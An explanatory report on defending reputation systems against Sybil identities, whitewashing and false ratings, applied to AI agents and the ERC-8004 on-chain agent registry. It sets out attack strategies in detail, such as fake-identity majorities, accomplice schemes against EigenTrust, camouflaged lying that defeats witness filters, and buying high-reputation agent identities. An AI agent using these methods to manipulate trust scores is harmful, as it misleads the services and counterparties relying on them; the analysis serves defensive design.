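Friedman and Resnick show that, in a large population where members make rare mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than one in which newcomers hand something over to established members. Established members must earn enough more than newcomers to make starting over under a new name unattractive, and this transfer creates that difference with the least waste. The population loses more as turnover rises, from 0.5 per cent of possible earnings when one member in a hundred leaves each round to 14 per cent when one in four does. The loss would be near the higher figure for agents that an owner starts for a single job and then deletes, if each had its own name.

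Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who hold back a new buyer's goods until the cheque clears, and traders of playing cards who expect the partner without a reputation to send their card first. They point out that probation at low stakes wastes more than a direct transfer does. The catalogue's eight reviewed corrections are a probation of this kind, and the reviewer's time is lost. Paying newcomers less for the same data would also deter whitewashing, and the catalogue's owners would keep the difference.

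Two assumptions in the model favour cooperation. Members don't know in advance when they will leave, so they can't plan to cheat just before leaving. The public history also contains no false reports.

### Why an open network cannot count its members

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers systems that protect themselves through redundancy, for instance by storing copies of a file with several parties. The catalogue would also rely on redundancy if the service agent asked three counterparties to confirm each large price change and followed the majority. If the agent draws the three at random from 100 names and one attacker holds 60 of them, the attacker will have a majority about 65 per cent of the time.

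Without an authority to certify identities, the service agent can only test whether two names belong to different machines by setting work that one machine could not do alone. In Douceur's example, the service agent sends each name a random number. Whoever holds the name must find text to put around that number so that a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input, gives a result ending in a certain number of zeros. The puzzle can only be solved by trial and error, but checking the answer takes one calculation.

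Douceur proves four limits on what such tests can achieve:

- An attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 500 participants, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest one.
- If the service agent tests names one after another, an attacker can use the same machine for each in turn and present as many names as it likes.
- If the service agent also accepts any name that, say, ten accepted names vouch for, an attacker that has ten names accepted can add an unlimited number of others.
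- If honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with one ordinary machine can show a different name to each group of ten. Among 1,000 honest participants, it can obtain enough vouchers for 100 names.

Testing can keep Sybils out only if participants have nearly equal resources, the system tests everyone at the same time, and the number of participants vouching for each identity exceeds the number of faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. It is especially doubtful that AI agents would have nearly equal resources, since an attacker can rent computers for the few minutes a test lasts.

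The argument does not rule out making extra names harder to obtain or using a central authority. Many systems already depend on such an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies its members by internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses. Those organisations have other purposes, and Douceur warns that a change in their practice can unintentionally remove the protection.

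### Copying the network

A service that can't limit the number of names can't make extra names useless by using a symmetric scoring formula, as Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. A formula is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of reports, so that renaming the agents wouldn't change any agent's score. A rating site that pools everyone's reports and puts them through the beta formula is using a symmetric formula.

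A network of four agents shows why. A and B have each reported ten good dealings with C, and C has reported two with A, so C has the best record. The attacker, D, has dealt with no one. D now registers three new names, A′, B′ and C′, and uses them to file matching reports. A′ and B′ each report ten good dealings with C′, and C′ reports two with A′.

The site's records now contain two identical groups, the real one and its copy. Swapping A with A′, B with B′ and C with C′ would leave the pattern unchanged, so any symmetric formula must give C′ the same score as C. Any threshold that admits C also admits C′, which D controls. Another symmetric formula would not help, except one that gives everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing partners.

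D needs more names as the network grows, but a real attacker would rarely copy the whole network. One invented witness reporting eight good dealings is enough against the pooled beta formula. The theorem is useful because it also rules out more sophisticated symmetric formulas.

### Measuring trust from a chosen source

The service agent does know which of the two groups it has dealt with itself, and it can use this to tell them apart if it measures trust outwards from itself. One way is to treat each record of good dealings as a pipe whose capacity is the number of dealings. The service agent's trust in another agent is then the maximum flow, the largest amount that could run through the pipes from the service agent to that agent.

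Suppose the service agent has had ten good dealings with A and six with B. A reports eight with C, and B reports five. Eight units of trust can reach C through A and five through B, so C's trust is 13. The copies A′, B′ and C′ get no trust because no chain of dealings links the service agent to them.

D can do better by dealing honestly with A twice, which creates a pipe of capacity 2 from A to D. It then registers 100 new names and reports 1,000 good dealings with each. Any trust that reaches these names must still pass through the pipe from A to D, so none of them can score more than 2. In any network, however many identities an attacker has, the total trust that can flow to all of them at the same time is at most the combined capacity of the pipes that lead to them from honest agents.

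D's names are limited to 2 units in total only if the service agent computes the flow to all of them at the same time. If it computes the flow to each name separately, each of D's 100 names scores 2, for a total of 200. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Maximum flow passes Cheng and Friedman's test, because no Sybil outranks an agent that the attacker itself could not outrank. But if a score of 2 entitles each name to a free service, D can claim it 100 times. The service agent can prevent this by computing one joint flow to all the applicants, but honest agents that depend on the same pipe would then have to share the 2 units with D's names.

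Any rule that lets strangers earn trust through an intermediary has another weakness. Suppose an honest newcomer does useful work for D, and D reports it. If the service agent trusts D a little, a reasonable rule will give the newcomer some credit. But D can also invent a newcomer and report the same work, and the service agent can't tell the two cases apart. Seuken and Parkes (2011) used an argument of this type in *On the sybil-proofness of accounting mechanisms* to prove that, under a few plausible requirements, an attacker can always get unlimited work without doing any in return.

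Stannat and colleagues dispute the "none", because D had to work for the service agent before its reports carried any weight. They report that Seuken and Parkes agreed. When that work is counted, an attack is ruinous for the network only if the attacker's gain can grow without limit while its real work stays the same. A system could prevent all such attacks and still let an attacker take out several times what it put in. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse also accept that some gain will remain, and they limit it by making trust decay.

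### EigenTrust and the well-behaved accomplice

EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, gives each participant a single rank that everyone uses. Each participant *i* subtracts its bad dealings with *j* from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total over all partners. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. The algorithm repeats one step until the ranks stop changing:

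new rank of *j* = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢⱼ × old rank of *i*) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

Participants thus pass their rank on to those they trust, so the opinions of highly ranked participants carry more weight. In each step, a fraction *a* of all rank goes to a fixed list of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. Participant *j*'s share of that fraction is *p*ⱼ, which is zero for anyone not on the list.

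The pre-trusted peers break the symmetry that Cheng and Friedman's theorem requires. A copied network would contain copies of these peers, but the copies would not be on the pre-trusted list. If no honest participant trusts any member of a malicious group, the group's rank is multiplied by 1 − *a* at every step and approaches zero, regardless of how many identities the group has or how strongly its members recommend one another. However, somebody must choose the list, and Stannat and colleagues conclude that EigenTrust is not fully distributed.

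A malicious group can get around this by behaving well towards outsiders. One member, the accomplice, provides good service to everyone and earns honest praise. It gives all its own trust to a second member, which cheats its customers and returns all its trust to the accomplice. If honest participants, including the pre-trusted ones, give a share *x* of their trust to the accomplice, the two members' share of all rank settles at

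(1 − *a*)*x* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*x*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.05, the pair ends up with 31 per cent of all rank, although honest participants gave it only 5 per cent of their trust. Rank keeps entering the pair and leaves only through the fraction *a*. The cheat alone holds almost 15 per cent, which in a network with 1,000 honest participants is about 200 times what the average one has. Victims can stop trusting the cheat, but their complaints count as zero rather than as negative trust, so they can't cancel the accomplice's recommendation.

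Raising *a* to 0.5 would reduce the pair's share to under 5 per cent. But half of all rank would then go to the pre-trusted peers in every step, and everyone else's conduct would matter much less. With no pre-trusted peers, *a* would be zero and the pair would eventually absorb all the rank in the network.

The accomplice builds trust as a delayed betrayer does, but it never has to betray anyone itself. Its record stays perfect while a second identity makes the profit. A defence against Sybils doesn't prevent this, because the pair needs only two identities and all the accomplice's dealings with outsiders are genuine.

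### Counting links to honest participants

SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008) are designed to limit how many Sybils a network accepts instead of scoring them. Both start from a graph in which each link connects two people who know each other. An attacker can easily invent identities and link them to one another, but it has to win over a real person for each link to an honest participant.

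In SybilGuard, every participant traces routes through this graph. Each keeps a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing link, so two routes that arrive by the same link follow the same path from then on. A participant accepts a stranger if the stranger's route crosses its own. In a well-connected network of *n* honest participants, routes of roughly √*n* log *n* steps will almost always cross.

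A Sybil's route can reach the honest part of the network only through one of the attacker's links to it, and all the routes that use the same link merge into a single path. Each participant along that path keeps a list of the identities whose routes reach it, with one entry for each step in a route's length. Each link can therefore admit at most about √*n* log *n* Sybils. SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones, which lowers the limit to about log *n* per link. In a network of a million participants, that is a thousand times fewer Sybils, ignoring constant factors.

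The proofs of these bounds assume that the attacker has few links to honest participants. This matters because the total number of accepted Sybils is the number per link multiplied by the number of links. Suppose agents treated one successful transaction as a link. If each transaction cost the attacker 5 euros and each link let in ten Sybils, an accepted Sybil would cost 50 cents. If agents accepted every request to connect, it would cost nothing. With too many links, honest participants' routes also begin to enter the attacker's part of the graph, and the guarantee no longer holds.

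The method can also mistake honest agents for Sybils. Suppliers in one region, for example, may deal mostly with one another and have few contacts elsewhere, just as a cluster of Sybils would. According to Such, the approach doesn't suit open multi-agent systems, because agents there act for owners who may not know one another in the real world. Companies could use signed contracts as links, but a newcomer would then need a contract before it could earn trust.

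### Fees, deposits and proof of personhood for fleets of agents

An entry fee makes newcomers pay their dues in money. To deter an attacker that can make 10,000 euros from one false price after spending 40 euros on good dealings, the fee would have to be at least 9,960 euros. An honest supplier that makes a profit of 20 euros per dealing would need about 500 dealings to earn that back.

Unequal wealth makes it harder, and sometimes impossible, to set an entry fee that deters cheating without keeping out poor members. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, members stay for ten rounds on average, so full cooperation is worth 10 to each of them. A unit of money is worth 1 to poor members and 0.01 to rich ones. Since cheating once brings in 1, a fee must exceed 100 to deter the rich, but no poor member would pay more than 10 to join.

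With AI agents, the total fee also depends on whether each agent or each owner counts as a member. A logistics company may have good reasons to run 2,000 agents, one for each lorry. At 100 euros per agent, it would pay 200,000 euros, while an attacker that needs only one name would pay 100. Charging each owner once would be fairer, but the service would have to know which agents belong to the same owner, which unlinkability prevents.

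Traupman describes systems that require anyone opening an account to perform a computation or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to tell people from programs. Douceur's results imply that requiring a computation favours whoever has the most hardware. A CAPTCHA makes little sense where every legitimate applicant is a program.

A deposit, or stake, costs an honest member less than a fee because the member gets the money back. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a deposit of 10,000 euros costs 500 euros a year. For the company with 2,000 agents, separate deposits would tie up 20 million euros and cost 1 million euros a year. Somebody must also decide when a member forfeits its deposit. Plain fees need no such judge, which Friedman and Resnick mention as an advantage.

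Multiple identities can undermine deposits as well. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider) studies blockchain services that confiscate, or "slash", the deposit of a participant that attacks. An owner with several identities can keep some of them, and their deposits, out of the attack, or attack through several at once. The paper proves that no slashing rule for these networks prevents both.

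Proof of personhood ties identities to people instead of money. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability fails online because identities are disposable, not because people are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee receives exactly one online persona. Newer schemes, such as World ID, scan people's irises to enforce the same limit.

Friedman and Resnick had already suggested once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary issues each person one identifier per community, without needing to learn which identifier it is. In their analogy for the cryptography, the applicant puts a letter with the chosen identifier in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the unseen letter. Members can still use ordinary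 names, but others have reason to distrust anyone who does, since an honest member could have used a permanent identifier. In a version that Such and colleagues built into an agent platform, agents consider a reputation only if it belongs to a permanent identity. This version needs trusted identity providers, which are easier to support on the internet than in a network of small sensors.

A credential of this kind shows that a person is behind an agent, but a rule of one agent per person would shut out the logistics company. The service could instead let each owner register any number of agents under one credential and keep a common record for all of them. A replacement agent would then inherit its predecessor's record, so the owner could no longer use a new agent for whitewashing. The service could also count all reports from one owner as coming from a single witness.

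A common record also has a weakness, because one agent can betray counterparties many times while the other agents' good outcomes keep the owner's score high. If 2,000 agents have 18 good outcomes each, their owner has 36,000, and a single agent could commit 3,999 betrayals without bringing the owner's score below a threshold of 0.9. The service can prevent this by requiring a score of 0.9 from both the owner and the individual agent, but each new lorry's agent then has to complete eight reviewed dealings before it can write to the catalogue, even if its owner has been reliable for years.

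Attackers can also get credentials from other people. If people will lend theirs for 100 euros, a new name with write access costs an attacker 140 euros, including the eight good dealings. That is more than three times the 40 euros it paid before, but still far less than the 10,000 euros it can gain from a false price.

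## Can false ratings be recognised and discounted?

A service agent can filter out most false ratings if most witnesses are honest, or if it can compare what each witness said in the past with its own experience. Often it can rely on neither, because an attacker can create a majority with fake identities, and an agent turns to witnesses mainly when it has little experience to compare their reports with.

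The law has offered little help against false ratings. A cheated buyer can sue the seller for breach of contract, but *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) describes false ratings as unethical rather than illegal. Some countries have since banned fake reviews, but someone still has to show that a particular rating was false.

### False ratings and unequal service

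Dellarocas (2000), in *Immunizing Online Reputation Reporting Systems Against Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior*, distinguishes false ratings from unequal service. In ballot stuffing, accomplices give a seller falsely high ratings. In bad-mouthing, buyers give a seller falsely low ones, for instance to help a rival seller. A seller can also discriminate by serving a few buyers worse than the rest or by serving a few exceptionally well.

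A supplier that discriminates between buyers can mislead some of them even when every witness is honest. Suppose it sends accurate prices to nine other catalogues and false ones to the service agent's. The nine witnesses truthfully vouch for the supplier, and the service agent gives it access.

One of Dellarocas's remedies is to hide the parties' identities from one another and show only their reputations. A bad-mouther then can't pick out the seller it wants to harm, and a seller can't pick out the buyers it wants to treat badly. But accomplices can still find each other, for example by agreeing that their prices will end in 37 cents. The remedy also doesn't suit the catalogue, where a supplier needs to know whose prices it is correcting.

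His other remedy, cluster filtering, deals with the falsely high ratings that remain. The buyer collects ratings from people whose past ratings resemble its own, divides them into a high group and a low group, and uses only the low group. If a seller has ratings of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00, the filter discards the last two and gives the seller a score of 0.35. This also removes honest high ratings from the few buyers the seller favours, but those wouldn't help an ordinary buyer anyway. Because the method always discards the high group, it fails against bad-mouthing. If the three low ratings were the false ones, they would determine the seller's score.

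### Removing ratings that deviate from the majority

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004), in *Filtering Out Unfair Ratings in Bayesian Reputation Systems*, proposed a filter that can remove both high and low ratings. It extends the beta formula as follows:

1. Compute the supplier's score from all the witnesses' reports together.
2. For each witness, use the beta distribution to work out which scores are plausible given that witness's report alone, leaving out a small percentage at each end.
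3. Remove every witness whose plausible range doesn't include the joint score.
4. Compute the score again from the remaining reports, and repeat until the filter removes nobody else.

Suppose ten witnesses each report on ten dealings with a supplier that usually sends false prices. The honest witnesses report two good outcomes and eight bad ones, while the liars report ten good ones. If the filter leaves out 1 per cent at each end, an honest report is compatible with scores from 0.04 to 0.57 and a false one with scores from 0.66 to almost 1. Which reports the filter rejects depends on how many witnesses are lying.

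| Honest witnesses | Liars | Score from all ten | Witnesses the filter removes | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.44 | The liars | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.60 | All ten | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.75 | The honest ones | 0.99 |

With seven liars, the filter does more harm than good. The unfiltered score of 0.75 would have kept the supplier out of the catalogue, but the filter removes the honest witnesses, which raises the score well above the threshold of 0.9.

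A few liars, or even one, can also defeat the filter, even when honest reports far outnumber false ones. For example, an honest supplier has three customers, each of whom reports 50 good dealings and no bad ones. An attacker opens 20 new accounts and files one false complaint from each. The joint score is now 151/172, or 0.88. Each customer's record is compatible only with scores above 0.91, so the filter removes all three customers' reports. A single complaint is such weak evidence that it is compatible with any score from 0.005 to 0.90, so all 20 complaints stay. The supplier's final score is 1/22, or about 0.05.

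### Judging witnesses by their earlier reports

TRAVOS, one of the systems that Kerr and Cohen defeated, discounts reports from witnesses whose earlier reports were inaccurate. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) contrast it with methods that use only the reports themselves and usually assume that liars are in the minority.

The service agent asks witnesses about a supplier only when it isn't confident enough in its own score for that supplier. It uses the beta distribution to calculate this confidence, the probability that the supplier's real rate of good conduct lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, its confidence is 0.87 after eight good dealings and 0.95 after eighteen. If the agent requires a confidence of 0.95, it stops asking witnesses after the eighteenth dealing, and false ratings of that supplier can no longer influence it.

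Until then, it has to decide how much weight each witness deserves. When a witness praises a supplier, the service agent looks for other suppliers that the same witness rated similarly and with which it has dealt itself. As an illustration, suppose it asks how likely it is that these suppliers behave well more than half the time:

- If nine of its ten dealings with them went well, the probability is 0.994, and the witness gets almost full weight.
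- If only one of the ten went well, the probability is 0.006, and the witness gets almost none.
- If it has had no such dealings, the probability is 0.5.

In a simplified version used in later tests, the agent multiplies a witness's good and bad ratings by this weight before putting them into the beta formula. If the discredited witness reports 20 good dealings, together they count for about an eighth of one dealing. But if a single unknown witness falsely reports 20, they count for ten and give the supplier a score of 11/12, or 0.92, which would be enough to open the catalogue.

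Teacy and colleagues say the service agent could treat other agents' reports as its own observations if witnesses told the truth and the supplier behaved the same way towards everyone. If a report is wrong, the agent can't tell which of these two conditions failed. When a supplier serves an honest witness well and the agent badly, the agent therefore gives that witness's reports less weight, as it would a liar's. TRAVOS also treats a witness's accuracy as constant, so a witness can build up trust with true reports and then abuse it, as a supplier does in delayed betrayal.

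### Six attacks on four trust models

In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared the majority filter and TRAVOS with iCLUB and a personalised model by Zhang and Cohen. iCLUB groups similar ratings and keeps those in the same group as the buyer's own. If the buyer has too little experience of the seller, iCLUB uses ratings from witnesses who agreed with the buyer about other sellers, and if there are none, it follows the majority. The personalised model compares a witness's ratings with the buyer's for sellers that both have rated. When there are few of these sellers, it relies more on how well the witness agrees with everyone else.

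The simulated market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers, half of them dishonest. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, shared half of all sales, and the dishonest one had hired some of the buyers to lie. Each buyer made one purchase a day for 100 days, and honest buyers chose whichever large seller their trust model scored higher. The liars made up either 6 or 14 of the 20 buyers and used one of these strategies:

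- *Constant lying:* always praise dishonest sellers and criticise honest ones.
- *Camouflage:* rate the small sellers truthfully at first, then start lying about everyone.
- *New accounts:* post one false rating a day and return under a new name the next day.

In the table, 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest large seller, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. Each figure is an average over 50 runs and can slightly exceed 1 because the number of purchases varied by chance.

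| Trust model | Constant, 6 liars | Camouflage, 6 liars | New accounts, 6 liars | Constant, 14 liars | Camouflage, 14 liars | New accounts, 14 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalised | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
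| TRAVOS, then majority filter | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| TRAVOS, then iCLUB | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Personalised, then majority filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Personalised, then iCLUB | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

No single model withstood all six attacks. The majority filter failed against six liars who kept changing their names, for the reason the 20 complaints illustrate. The filter worked at first, but the dishonest seller overtook its rival around day 45, when honest buyers' records had grown long. iCLUB's results against 14 constant liars varied widely between runs. An honest buyer could settle on either large seller, judge that one correctly from its own experience, and keep misjudging the other because the majority lied about it.

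TRAVOS and the personalised model failed completely against 14 liars with new accounts, because a witness who rates once and disappears leaves almost nothing to compare. Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem soft punishment. Suppose each honest witness has a weight of 0.6, each liar 0.4, and everyone rates a seller once. With six honest witnesses and 14 liars, an honest seller scores

(0.6 × 6 + 1) / (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 + 2) = 0.41

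and a dishonest one scores 0.59. The model has correctly identified every liar, but there are so many of them that they still win.

The last four rows of the table show a combination that Zhang and colleagues call Discount-then-Filter. It uses TRAVOS or the personalised model to weight the witnesses, drops everyone with a weight below 0.5, and applies the majority filter or iCLUB to the remaining ratings. In the example, the cutoff removes all 14 liars, and the honest seller's score rises to 7/8. The filter now receives ratings from an honest majority, which is the situation it was designed for.

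The order in which the methods are applied matters. When Zhang and colleagues applied the majority filter before TRAVOS, the result against 14 constant liars was −1.01, because the filter had already removed the honest ratings and TRAVOS could not recover them by weighting those that remained.

One version of Discount-then-Filter, TRAVOS followed by the majority filter, still failed, scoring −0.57 against 14 camouflaged liars. The liars' early truthful ratings had raised most of their weights slightly above 0.5, so they passed the cutoff and outvoted the honest witnesses in the filter. The other versions did well, but their success often depended on a small margin, since many liars' weights were only just below 0.5. The simulated liars didn't know about the cutoff or try to stay above it, as a real attacker might. The cutoff also makes it easy to exclude an honest newcomer, who starts at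 0.5 and falls below it after one unlucky comparison.

The sellers in this test were either always honest or always dishonest. If a seller practised delayed betrayal, honest witnesses would contradict one another, because some would have dealt with it before it began to cheat and others afterwards. Zhang and colleagues left the combination of cheating sellers and lying witnesses for later work.

### How much information is left under the worst attack

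Testing six attacks can't rule out that a seventh would succeed. In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) therefore ask how much the service agent could learn from the ratings if the liars chose the best possible strategy. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An attack is less harmful when the ratings carry more information.

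In their model, each witness has seen a good or a bad outcome, with equal probability, and reports one or the other. A share *p* of witnesses is honest and always reports what it saw. If the others tell the truth with probability *a*, a rating is true with probability *m* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and it carries

1 + *m* log₂ *m* + (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *m*)

bits of information. This is 1 when all ratings are true and also when all are false, since an agent that knows they are false can reverse them. It is 0 when half are true.

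If 70 per cent of witnesses are honest, the rest do the most harm by always lying, and each rating then carries 0.12 bits of information. If only 30 per cent are honest and the rest always lie, each rating still carries 0.12 bits, because an agent that knows the proportions can reverse the ratings. The liars would do more harm by telling the truth two times in seven, because half of all ratings would then be true and the agent would learn nothing from them.

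When a witness rates repeatedly, the harm also depends on whether the service agent can later find out which ratings were true. The table shows the model's results for two ratings in a row, with 70 per cent of witnesses honest. If no witness lied, the two ratings together would carry 2 bits of information.

| What dishonest witnesses do | Agent can't check the first rating | Agent can check the first rating |
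|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth, then lie (camouflage) | 1.12 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Lie both times | 0.24 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Tell the truth once or not at all, at random | 0.56 bits | 0.64 bits |

If the agent can't check ratings, it can't tell true ones from lies, so an attacker gains nothing by using camouflage to build up trust and only gives the agent a true rating. If the agent can check, it detects constant liars at once, but camouflage works no better than constant lying because it still gives the agent one fully reliable rating.

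The last row shows the most harmful strategy against an agent that can check. A dishonest witness tells the truth the first time with probability 1/3. The second time, it always lies if it told the truth before, and otherwise lies with probability 1/2. Wang and colleagues prove that the most harmful strategy for longer sequences has a similar form, with lies more likely than the truth from the start. They conclude that camouflage is far from the most harmful attack.

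They also calculate what share of witnesses must be dishonest before they can make ratings worthless. Half is enough if the agent can't check. If the agent can check with any accuracy better than guessing, the honest share must be at most 1/2ⁿ for *n* ratings, or one witness in 32 for five ratings.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that when most witnesses in their market were liars, camouflage turned TRAVOS from a success into a failure. The difference is that the calculation in bits assumes an agent that knows the share of honest witnesses and the liars' strategy, and draws every possible conclusion from them. Such an agent would expect the camouflaged witnesses to begin lying. TRAVOS makes no allowance for this, so it gives them more weight just before they do. The theorem therefore describes the best any scoring rule could achieve, and a rule in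 actual use may do much worse.

The same idealisation explains why dropping suspected liars helped in the simulations. An agent that interprets every rating correctly never gains by ignoring one, since even a known liar's ratings may contain information. Removing witnesses helps only when an agent uses a cruder rule that would otherwise count their lies as evidence.

The measure also weights every rating equally. An attacker may be willing to give informative ratings of nine unimportant suppliers and lie only about the tenth, its accomplice. This is a form of value imbalance, carried out by a witness instead of a supplier. If the service agent believes the lie, the attack succeeds, even though the ten ratings together give the agent plenty of information.

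### More detailed ratings

*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, 2017) extends the analysis to witnesses who report how many of their *n* dealings went well. If the service agent knows *n*, liars can make such reports worthless only when the share of honest witnesses is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or one in ten for nine dealings.

Suppose that 30 per cent of witnesses are honest and each witness has had nine dealings with a supplier. A witness can report any number of good outcomes from zero to nine, and the liars' best strategy is to choose at random among the nine false counts. The reported count then has a 30 per cent chance of being correct, while each of the other nine has a chance of about 8 per cent, so the agent can still learn something from the report even though most witnesses are lying.

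When fewer than one witness in ten is honest, liars who want to hide everything must sometimes tell the truth. Wang compares this to a card game with only an ace, a king and a queen. If a player holds the king and knows that the opponent always lies, then an opponent who claims to hold the queen must hold the ace.

Wang also used the analysis to build a method for computing trust, which interprets witnesses' reports on the assumption that dishonest witnesses follow the worst-case strategy. In simulations, it predicted sellers' reliability more accurately than three other models, TRAVOS, BLADE and MET. Its advantage against weaker attacks is more informative than its advantage against the worst-case attack, which it was built to handle.

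### When honest witnesses disagree

A rating that deviates from others may still be honest and accurate. One company may consider a price correction late after an hour and another only after a week, so they rate the same supplier differently. Wang and colleagues assume that honest witnesses report exactly what they saw, but they note that differences in taste make past ratings harder to judge. An agent that disagrees with a rating can't conclude that the witness lied. In the extreme case, the agent can only guess whether a witness lied, and ratings again become worthless once half the witnesses are liars.

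A common remedy is to have witnesses rate each aspect of a service separately, such as speed and accuracy, so that the agent using the ratings can decide which aspects matter. Wang's thesis finds that this can make a system less robust against liars. Grouping witnesses with similar ratings improves robustness, and smaller groups improve it further, down to groups of one. BLADE tracks each witness individually, learning how their ratings relate to the truth and reinterpreting them, so a witness that is always too strict remains useful. But the agent knows less about smaller groups, and it knows nothing about a new witness.

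Differences in service are harder to handle. Wang observes that when a supplier treats two groups of customers differently, their contradictory ratings can reduce each group's trust in the other's recommendations. If a supplier cheats one catalogue out of ten, the majority filter may discard the victim's complaint as an outlier, and the other nine may then give less weight to the victim's warnings about other suppliers.

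A liar can imitate these honest differences. An honest witness in another region might give recommendations that match the service agent's own experience in nine dealings out of ten, because prices there sometimes differ. An attacker can achieve the same record by recommending suppliers truthfully nine times and lying once. In the TRAVOS example, both witnesses have a weight of 0.994. If each now reports 20 good dealings with a different new supplier, both suppliers score 0.95 and can write to the catalogue, although one is the attacker's accomplice.

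## What happened when AI agents were given a public reputation registry?

The registry filled up within months, but most of its ratings gave agents no sound basis for trusting one another. It follows *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for listing AI agents and ratings of them on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can read and, for a small fee, write to. The standard was proposed so that agents in different organisations could find and assess one another without prior dealings. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

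The catalogue's service agent could use such a registry as a ready source of witness reports. It could look up an unknown supplier and grant write access if the supplier's average rating was at least 90 out of 100.

### Three registries

The standard defines three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain. The identity registry assigns each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent and its services. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job and forfeits a deposit if it reports falsely.

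A rating consists of a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain address controlled by a secret key) can rate any agent except those they own or are authorised to operate. Owners and operators can get around this ban by opening another wallet.

Earlier drafts of the registry were stricter. In the first, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. A later draft from Ethereum kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live contracts require no authorisation and accept scores as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from bad-mouthing an agent, but the agent could still have authorised its own extra wallets to praise it. According to the later draft, Sybil attacks remained possible.

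The standard leaves scoring to separate services that are supposed to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Its own summary function returns a plain average over reviewers the caller must list, because an average over everyone would invite Sybil attacks.

An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, warns that the reputation transfers with the token. An attacker can therefore buy an identity with a good reputation, as well as abandon a bad one as a whitewasher does. The service agent would have to check when an identity was last transferred before relying on its record.

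### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
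| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
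| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few registrations led to a working agent. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no file, and bulk transactions had created almost half of the total. On BNB Smart Chain, more than half of the agents shared the same trading-agent description. Declared services may not work either. According to ASPERN's *rating changes*, an unaudited dashboard, only 279 of 2,088 agent hosts responded successfully when ASPERN contacted them on 30 November 2026.

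Xiong and colleagues argue that an average rating is a usable trust signal only under four conditions. The rating values must be comparable, and no one must be able to move the average at will with a few hostile ratings. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify, and manipulating the score must cost more than it yields.

### Values that don't belong in one average

SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's examples of what a rating can contain, including a quality score of 87 out of 100, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of 560 dollars. The average of these three numbers is about 402, which is meaningless because they measure different things in different units.

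Tags are supposed to keep such values apart, but reviewers choose their own tags and scales. Of 19 ratings on Ethereum with the tag "review", half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. A top mark of 5 on the first scale can then be mistaken for a very low score on the second.
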